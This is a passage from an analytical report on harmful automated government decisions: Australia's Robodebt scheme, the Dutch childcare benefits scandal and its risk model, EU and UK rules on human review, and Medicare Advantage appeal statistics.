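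Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, admitted that she had never read Carney's ruling of March 2017. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* reports her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That would have been about 33 decisions per employee, on top of their other work. But nobody needed to read all 13,000 to find this one, because Bundy's branch had compiled summaries of tribunal cases about the online system. By 18 May 2017, the version she sent to the department's chief counsel included Carney's ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. Neither Bundy nor the chief counsel acted on what the ruling meant for all the other cases.

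The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-tier decisions on social security, and that both departments set up systems to bring such decisions to senior officials' attention. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

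### Other warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had doubts about the scheme before it began. The Royal Commission found that both departments received many warnings, including these:

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that income assessment would not change. |
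| Mid-2015 | In the pilots, about 60 per cent of people did not respond. | The written brief on the results did not go to the head of Human Services. |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. | She went through her managers and then wrote to the department's head, who did not engage with her concerns. |
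| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts. | The minister dealt with some practical problems but kept averaging. |
| Mid-2017 | The consulting firm PwC prepared a critical report on the scheme. | Human Services never took delivery of it. |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference. | The department's head received a summary that evening, and the department did not seek outside advice. |
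| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. | Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. |

Taylor's case shows that staff could recognise the problem. As a good reviewer should, she reported a fault in the method as well as in single files, but she had no authority to stop its use. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that these deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but did not prompt either department to examine the whole scheme.

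The Clayton Utz advice came about because Carney had left the tribunal. In April 2018 he published an article on the scheme's legal flaws, and another tribunal member relied on it in a ruling. The article and the ruling led Social Services to consult the firm. Carney told The Canberra Times that he would have spoken out months later than he did if the tribunal had reappointed him.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also had a chance to stop the scheme. His office asked Social Services for its legal advice in early 2017. The department first withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it but falsely said that Human Services had changed the proposal to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the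 scheme was legal.

### The department's reasons

Human Services said that it had always used averaging, did so only as a "last resort", and first gave people a chance to correct the figures. Each point was partly true. The law allowed averaging in limited circumstances, and some people had been overpaid. The department had also used averaging before, but that earlier practice had relied on further evidence that pay was steady.

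The claim that averaging was a last resort is harder to defend. Bundy explained that the department averaged a person's income after two failed attempts to contact them. The department still had the power to ask the employer, as its officers had done for years. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system. The pilots had suggested that this would happen, because most people in them had not responded.

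In 2018 the department's new head, Renée Leon, asked whether the scheme was lawful. By her account, the chief counsel answered that a decision-maker could rely on the best evidence available at the time. The Royal Commission later said that the best available evidence must still be capable of supporting the decision. A yearly total alone cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

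The department also rejected claims that it had a high error rate. About 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the remainder a 20 per cent error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy. When a letter ended without a debt, the department might have asked a reasonable question and the recipient given a good answer. The 80 per cent also included debts that existed only because the department had averaged someone's pay.

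### How the courts ended it

In 2019 two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court, in *Masterton* and *Amato*. In March government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt, because her income had varied. The department could defend averaging and get a ruling on it, or recalculate the debt from other evidence. It recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. It had handled tribunal losses the same way for years.

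It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that a person's income had been steady over exactly the period the employer had reported. The department had meanwhile cancelled Amato's debt too, but according to Carney that case continued because the government would not pay interest on money it had already collected. The government settled it in November 2019 and accepted a court declaration that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

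On 19 November, shortly before that settlement became formal, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. A class action began the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for return of the money, and the government then announced the refunds and write-offs.

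### Compensation and findings about officials

The government settled the class action for $112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, and people received payments in September 2022. By then a new government had set up the Royal Commission, which obtained documents that the lawyers in the class action had not seen. According to the law firm's timeline, quoted in North Coast Voices, these showed that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2024 the lawyers appealed against the settlement to add claims of misfeasance, the deliberate misuse of public office.

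That led to a second settlement of $548.5 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It includes $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The two settlements and the $1.751 billion in written-off debts add up to about that much, so most of the cost seems to be money the government gave up claiming.

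In September 2026 parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* for the new payments. The plan was to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without an exemption, compensation for wrongly calculated income might have counted as income. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the class action has appealed over its own share.

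A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times. SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until September 2017, was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings on 11 March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

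The anti-corruption body cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about the missing legal change. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the new findings cleared him of that too. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial.

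## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, 2005 to 2021

In Michigan and Australia, computers produced the false accusations and debts. The Dutch tax office used a computer model only to choose which applications to check, and a civil servant then decided each case. Even so, the tax office wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

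Much of the harm came from a benefits law that the tax office applied very strictly, and from investigations that treated whole groups of parents as suspects. Many accounts centre on the risk-detection algorithm, which Bouwmeester describes as the basis of the anti-fraud policy, but a family could lose its benefit without being flagged by it.

### How a small fault could cost a year's benefit

The childcare benefit dates from 2005. The state pays from 33.3 per cent of the cost of registered childcare for families with high incomes to 96 per cent for those with low incomes, and parents pay the rest. The tax office pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so parents may have to repay any excess (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021).

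A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share, was enough for the tax office to reclaim everything it had paid and stop future payments.

In an invented example, a single mother's childcare costs €20,000 a year. The state pays €19,200 and she should pay the other €800, but she pays only €700. If the tax office based her benefit on the €19,900 the childcare centre received, she would be entitled to 96 per cent of that, or €19,104, and would have to repay €96. Under the strict reading, she had to repay all €19,200, 200 times as much.

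Poorer families owed more because they had received more. A parent whom staff had marked as a fraudster and who owed more than €3,000 was also labelled as having shown "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without anyone checking what she had intended. The tax office inferred intent from the size of the debt, much as Michigan had treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the tax office used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

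### Whole groups under suspicion

From 2011 the tax office focused increasingly on fraud. A criminal group then brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recounts this case in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In 2013 the tax office set up a team called CAF to look for organised abuse of taxes and benefits.

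Staff searched for people who had something in common with suspects, such as family ties, living conditions or nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The data protection authority later found that using nationality to look for organised fraud was unlawful and discriminatory.

Nextens reports that two childcare businesses noticed what was happening and complained. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax office was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A day-care centre in Almere raised the alarm after half its parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. The centre could compare dozens of cases, which a parent who knew only about her own could not do.

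### How the model chose applications

Every month the tax office's computer prepared a draft decision for each new or changed application. From April 2013 to November 2019, the risk classification model scored the drafts for childcare and rent benefits before they took effect. Applications with low scores went through automatically, so the default was to pay what the applicant had applied for, and the model picked out the exceptions.

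The finance ministry explained the scoring to parliament in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff gave the model thousands of applications that reviewers had already judged correct or incorrect. The model identified features that were more common among the incorrect ones and gave each a weight. One such feature might be that a family lived more than 10 kilometres from its childcare. The model then combined the weights that applied to a new application into a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

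Other features included the type of childcare, the number of children, existing benefit debts and whether the parent had a partner. A small personal contribution often raised the score, and low-income families made the smallest contributions. Income was also one of about 20 criteria, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks*. The tax office defended this by citing a statistical link between income and incorrect applications, and said it wanted to spare poor families large repayments later. But the ministry conceded that the checks themselves often led to large repayments because the law was so strict.

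The model also recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, counting people with dual nationality as Dutch. Not being a citizen raised the score, but never by enough on its own to get an application selected. The ministry said it included citizenship because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in staff's experience, non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes. The tax office removed citizenship from the childcare model in October 2018, as its predictive value declined. Another feature, the age of a person's citizen service number, indicated how long they had been in the country.

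Once the model was running, staff also trained it on reviewers' decisions about the applications it had selected. This could have taught it the tax office's mistakes. If a reviewer rejected an application because the office had lost the parent's documents, the model would have learned from it as an incorrect application. The tax office also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced the bias from training on only suspicious ones, but reviewers presumably judged those by the same strict rules.

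The data protection authority says staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores, and that in principle they checked everything above 0.8. The ministry says the number depended on how many staff were available. The model selected about 26,000 childcare applications in 80 months, or roughly 325 a month, so a monthly limit of 100 cannot have applied throughout.

### What the reviewer knew

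Amnesty International reports that the civil servant reviewing an application received no information about why it had a high score. According to the ministry, reviewers did not see the score either. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong.

Without a reason for the score, the reviewer could not investigate why the case looked unusual. If she had known that the distance from home to day care had counted against a mother, she could have asked about it and perhaps learned that the centre was next to the mother's workplace. Instead she had to look for any fault in the file, and under the strict reading even a small one could be decisive. She also could not tell the model's developers that a feature was misleading. Hiding the score may have protected against automation bias, because she could not defer to a number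 she had not seen, but she still knew that a person or a system had picked the file for checking.

Amnesty International found that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. It also says that selection led to an immediate suspension of payments. The ministry, however, says that people already receiving a benefit kept the old amount while they waited for a decision on an increase, while new applicants could wait up to several months for their first payment.

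The benefits agency, formerly part of the tax office, later examined how reviewers handled these cases. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compares 600 childcare applications chosen by the model with 600 that the tax office had checked because the benefit was high.

| Childcare applications in the sample | Chosen by the model | Chosen for a high benefit |
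|---|---|---|
| Applications examined | 600 | 600 |
| Staff wrote to ask for information | 448 | 499 |
| No complete reply | 221 | 197 |
| Staff sent a reminder after that | 71 | 14 |
| Staff telephoned the parent or someone else | 96 | 77 |
| Parent objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 81 |
| Objection or request succeeded | 46 | 51 |

The agency sampled equal numbers of applications with each outcome, so these figures are not rates for all parents. By law, staff had to send a reminder and wait for the deadline to pass before they stopped a benefit. Among 100 sampled cases in which the model had chosen the application and staff had then stopped the benefit, 88 parents had not fully answered the first letter, and only six of them got a reminder. In some procedures staff stopped the benefit on the same day they sent the reminder. As in Michigan, a failure to reply often decided the case,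 although here a person was handling it.

Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the nearly 93,000 childcare and rent applications that the model selected. This figure is weak evidence that the model was good at finding errors, because it includes parents who did not reply or had made trivial mistakes, and because the reviewers' decisions were often overturned when challenged.

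### Why contesting a decision rarely helped

The 93,000 selected applications led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. If every objection came from someone whose benefit was reduced or stopped by staff, about 6 in 100 of those people objected, close to the share of fraud cases resolved on appeal in Michigan. In the Dutch childcare sample, 46 of 67 objections and revision requests succeeded, so people who challenged a decision often had good grounds.

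A parent could also send the right documents and still lose the benefit. The ministry admitted that staff sometimes mislaid evidence or failed to record it properly, and then wrongly cut the benefit. The parent might have no way to prove that she had sent the documents.

Parents who went to court got little protection from the strict reading of the law, which judges upheld for years and the tax office applied until the end of 2019. The mother who had paid €700 of her €800 share could show that her debt was absurdly large, but not that she had paid in full. Unlike the Australian tribunal members who rejected averaged debts, Dutch judges mostly agreed with the tax office about what the law required.

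The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Four advisory bodies had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The data protection authority received a tip-off about nationality in April 2017. In July the tax office told the authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Almost two years later the head of the benefits division acknowledged that this answer had been partly wrong and partly incomplete.

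The scandal reached the wider public in 2018, and parliament set up an inquiry in July 2020. DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) summarises the inquiry's findings. The committee blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges. It said the finance ministry had run the benefit as a mass process, that judges had failed to protect individuals, and that parliament had continually received late, incomplete and wrong information. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, nearly three and a half years after the ombudsman's report.

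### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International attributes only part of the scandal to the model. It argues that the model was a form of racial profiling, because people without Dutch nationality were more likely to be checked, and a check exposed them to the system's other faults. On this view, the discrimination happened before a reviewer saw the file, whether or not the reviewer was prejudiced. The data protection authority also found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the finance minister for it in 2021.

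The government's figures support the concern about who faced these checks. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022) reports that reviewers checked about 79,000 people chosen by the model between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The ministry had pointed out earlier that poorer people receive the highest benefits, which may partly explain this, but it accepted that bias might also have played a role.

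Other evidence suggests that the model did not cause most of the financial harm. Some of the wrongful accusations date from 2012, before the model existed. The model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were officially recognized as victims by January 2024. About 44,000 people eventually received compensation, so the model had selected only about one in eight of them. The share could be somewhat higher, because the two figures come from different dates.

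The benefits agency also found no sign that reviewers treated the model's cases more harshly than others. Excluding parents who were sampled because they were already recognised as victims, 146 of 500 parents in the model's group and 145 of 500 in the comparison group were recognised victims. This offers only limited reassurance about the model, because both groups faced the same strict rules and the agency did not examine whether individual decisions were right. The comparison was also not entirely independent of the model, because the office had used data prepared for the model to find applicants with high benefits.

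The model also had some influence on the group investigations. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model. Four months later the ministry corrected this, saying that staff had added the risk scores to assessments of possible abuse and could pass them on to investigators. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores with outside partners had not led directly to cuts in benefits.

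Law and policy therefore explain most of the size of the losses, and the model partly explains who suffered them. If the law had been proportionate, a parent whom the model wrongly selected would have faced a delay and a request for documents. Under the strict law, even a random check could ruin a family, though random checks would not have fallen so heavily on poor and foreign parents. Automation as a whole did more damage than the model alone, because simple rules such as the €3,000 threshold let the tax office process thousands of people without considering their circumstances.

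### When the government paid by default

After the inquiry the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wrongly accused of fraud. It had expected several thousand victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people who had received compensation were not victims, citing seven people closely involved and internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, those 20,000 people would have received at least €600 million.

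NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains how this happened. The government counted parents as victims if the tax office had stopped their benefit without sending a "stop letter", because they had been given no chance to respond. The tax office kept a record of these letters, and officials warned from the start that it showed many of the parents had received one. But the ministry assumed the record was incomplete and believed parents who said they had received nothing. This was understandable, since staff had been losing parents' documents for years. Early in 2026, however, the government's audit service found no reason to doubt the record's accuracy.

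Insiders estimated the figure of 20,000. The ministry did not explicitly deny it, but said it could not draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. A stop letter also proves only that a parent had a chance to respond. She might still have lost a whole year's benefit over a small fault, and the reports do not establish how many of the 20,000 did. If the estimate is right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were victims, close to Bouwmeester's figure of 26,000 parents wrongly treated as frauds. The two figures use different definitions, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

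Errors from paying by default were even less likely to be discovered through appeals, since few people will contest a payment of €30,000. Only staff, auditors or journalists were likely to report them. According to NRC's sources, senior officials and politicians ignored the staff who did, because they feared the government would again be accused of treating citizens unfairly.

A mistaken payment harms the recipient far less than a mistaken demand for €19,200 does, which is a good argument for accepting some mistaken payments. But these payments delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The government does not plan to reclaim the money or work out how much it paid in error, and the recipients can still apply for further damages. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal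 geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reports that a court found one family, which had received almost €700,000, not to be a victim based on what is now known.

In September 2026 Ceulemans asked parliament to end compensation without prior checks (*Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie*, 2026). The same month Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the scheme, warned that it was again falling behind. The foundation that assesses most claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the target for the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents could get an offer in a third of the time through the ministry's online service, but four in five chose the foundation, where they could tell their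 story to a person.

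## The right to a human decision and how often people use it

In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, people formally challenged fewer than one in ten of the decisions against them. Lawmakers have nonetheless made individual rights a main remedy for bad automated decisions. Since 2018 they have required a human to take part in certain decisions, or allowed the people affected to ask for a human review afterwards.

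### The European and British rules

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must then have safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the result.

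The word "solely" left a gap, because one company's computer can produce a score that another company's employee acts on. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, which the bank was unable to explain. The ruling might not cover the Dutch risk model, which selected files for checking but left the outcome to a reviewer.

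The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits or credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

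The EU AI Act's Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of a decision's main elements and the system's role in it. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if a human made the decision on the basis of the system's output. A right like this could have helped the Dutch parents who asked what was wrong with their applications and got no answer. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so it could be argued that nobody can use the right yet.

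The AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Michigan's logic trees. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, covers automated processing of any kind.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they tell the person and let her respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations generally no longer need one of three specific grounds to leave humans out, and most of the protection now comes after the decision, if the person asks for it.

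### What Australia has done since Robodebt

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission into Robodebt wanted a legal framework and a monitoring body. It also wanted agencies to tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and publish their rules and algorithms for outside experts to check. Publishing the rules might have done the most to prevent Robodebt, because an expert who read the averaging rule could have seen how it would affect every seasonal worker.

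In its 2023 response, the government promised only to consider a framework and an audit agency, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department then held a consultation. Its paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, counted 46 instances of legislation authorising automated decisions. Some included detailed safeguards, while others only gave permission.

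In January 2026 the country's information regulator published a study of 23 agencies with such permission. Only four disclosed on their websites that they automated decisions, and none published guidelines on how they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The government has since told the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework. It also proposed a disability insurance bill that would let computers make decisions involving discretion and judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would make those decisions harder to review.

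Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, let humans override the computer in high-risk uses, and create a public register of systems under the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) acknowledges that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own framework. OPAX's parliamentary record, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no stage after the day of introduction.

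A smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must start to include information about automated decisions, according to a submission by the Attorney-General's Department. This will help researchers and journalists more than someone who has just received a debt notice and does not think to look for a privacy policy.

The government has gone back to automating some welfare penalties, which it had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply the law correctly. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that the penalties would resume in late October, with software changes and better staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with unlawful decisions.

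### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Better laws may not solve the problem if people cannot do what the laws require. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and policy documents that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions protect few people, because a human already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public uses, such as criminal sentencing. Elsewhere, cursory human approval is enough to avoid the restrictions. A clerk who approves 600 decisions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, yet on a literal reading the decisions are no longer solely automated. A right to human review after the decision helps only if people who have already been harmed ask for it.

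Regulators have tried to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that none of the policies defines the term, though they suggest three conditions: reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. But judges who use risk scores can already disagree with them. Explanations do not reliably help either, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Telling people to check everything does not remove automation bias, as Skitka's students showed.

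Under some guidance, frequent agreement with the algorithm counts as a sign that the human plays no real part in the decision. Green thinks this gets the remedy wrong, because an agency that expects its staff to correct an algorithm often should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Green's other main objection is that human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies that produced the system all blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose a technology known to be less accurate on Black faces.

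The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on human oversight in *State v. Loomis* when it allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence. If it does, the court has to ask whether the score is good enough, even though judges have discretion over how to use it.

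Green would therefore make the institution justify the system before using it:

1. The agency rules out uses that violate fundamental rights, however accurate the algorithm is.
2. It considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that need little discretion. An untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In the cases between, humans decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.
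3. If the plan depends on human oversight, the agency tests whether people can do it, first with laypeople and then with its own staff. It keeps monitoring them after the launch.
4. It publishes its reasons, and the public or an elected body must approve them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

Robodebt should have failed the second step, because the department already knew that averaging rarely gave the right amount.

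### The reply from defenders of individual review

An approval process depends on what the agency discloses. The Robodebt proposal went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging, and officials could have left it out of a public report as well. Approval before launch also cannot deal with unusual cases nobody foresaw, so someone still has to look at them when they arrive.

There is also a principled case for individual review. Green cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. On this view, the fruit picker is entitled to have someone consider her own year, even if averaging gives the right answer for most other people. Green agrees for decisions of that kind, but also cites the law professor Aziz Huq for the view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

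Individual challenges can also catch errors that oversight bodies miss. The Ombudsman reported that Robodebt's rules reflected the law, and the government gave up averaging only after Masterton and Amato had gone to court. One person's case can expose a rule that has harmed thousands, so a right that few people use may still protect many others, but only if the agency applies the result to everyone else. Human Services failed to do that after its tribunal losses.

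Green's argument is therefore a good reason not to approve a system merely because people can ask for a review, but a weaker reason to remove the review, which Green does not propose.

### Who appeals when an insurer refuses care

The US Medicare Advantage programme has unusually detailed figures on how often people contest decisions. Private insurers run its health plans for older and disabled people. Patients often need the insurer's approval before an expensive treatment, and a refusal stands unless the patient or provider appeals. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures do not separate these from requests that staff handled, so they cannot be used to judge the algorithms.

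In 2024 insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 refusals, and roughly 3.7 million stood.

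The appeal rate rose from about 1 per cent between 2014 and 2016 to 7.5 per cent in 2019, although the earlier figure also includes refusals to pay for care already received. Some insurers made appealing harder. In 2015, government auditors faulted 45 per cent of the contracts they examined for refusal letters with missing or wrong information, according to MedCity News' *Three fourths of Medicare Advantage denials overturned on appeal* (2018).

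KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a success rate of 67 per cent for appeals in 2025. The new figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, so it does not establish that appeals have become less successful. Insurers also do not have to publish the number of appeals behind the rate, so an insurer that reports no successful appeals may have rejected all of them or received none.

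Across three kinds of care after a hospital stay, appeals were more common where they succeeded less often, the opposite of what we would expect if people appealed mainly because they had good grounds. The refusal and appeal rates come from federal reviews that KFF summarises in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The costs are what traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative, paid for an average stay in 2023.

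| | Long-term care hospital | Inpatient rehabilitation | Skilled nursing facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment per stay | $43,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 |
| Requests refused | 65% | 54% | 12% |
| Refusals appealed | 36% | 31% | 18% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 36% | 43% | 95% |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | 13% | 13% | 17% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. People appealed most often when the care cost the most, although those appeals were the least likely to succeed. Three kinds of care are too few to establish a rule, and the patients differ in how ill they are. But in traditional Medicare's own approval process in 2022, the refusals appealed more often were also overturned less often. Patients and providers appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of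 refusals but won 63.9 per cent of those appeals.

Appeal rates also vary widely between insurers, from 1.6 per cent of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may be less inclined to appeal against their own organisation, or may settle disagreements before an appeal is needed. A hospital that cannot discharge a patient has a reason to appeal and staff who can do it, whereas someone who needs a walking aid may have to appeal without help.

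These figures do not show who gave up or why. Surveys offer a partial explanation. KFF found that one in four insured adults had trouble understanding terms their insurer used. Many people in another KFF survey did not know how to appeal, according to *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms* by Sun Knowledge, a company that sells billing services.

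### Why successful appeals do not reveal the other errors

Although more than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded in 2019, a much smaller share of all refusals was probably wrong. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, had experts examine a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13 per cent of refusals met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approved.

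Combining the sample with the appeal rate gives a range for the errors that nobody contested. Of every 100 refusals in 2019, about 13 were wrong and people appealed 7.5:

- If every appealed refusal was wrong, the other 5.5 errors were among the 92.5 refusals that nobody appealed, an error rate of about 6 per cent.
- If none of the appealed refusals was wrong, all 13 errors were among those 92.5, a rate of about 14 per cent.

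The error rate among unappealed refusals was therefore between 6 and 14 per cent, far below the success rate on appeal. This is approximate, since it combines data from one week at 15 insurers with a year's appeals across the whole programme. If that range still held in 2024, between about 200,000 and 500,000 of the year's unappealed refusals were wrong.

The success rate of appeals can be higher than the error rate for several reasons. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and a doctor may send a document that was missing from the original request. The insurer may also reverse a refusal it still thinks was right. If it upholds the refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. When few people appeal, giving in may cost the insurer less.

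In Michigan, people who appealed also usually won, but the state reversed 70 per cent of the cases that nobody had appealed. Appeals can therefore have a high success rate whether the number of hidden errors is modest or very large.

### What an organisation needs to learn from a reversal

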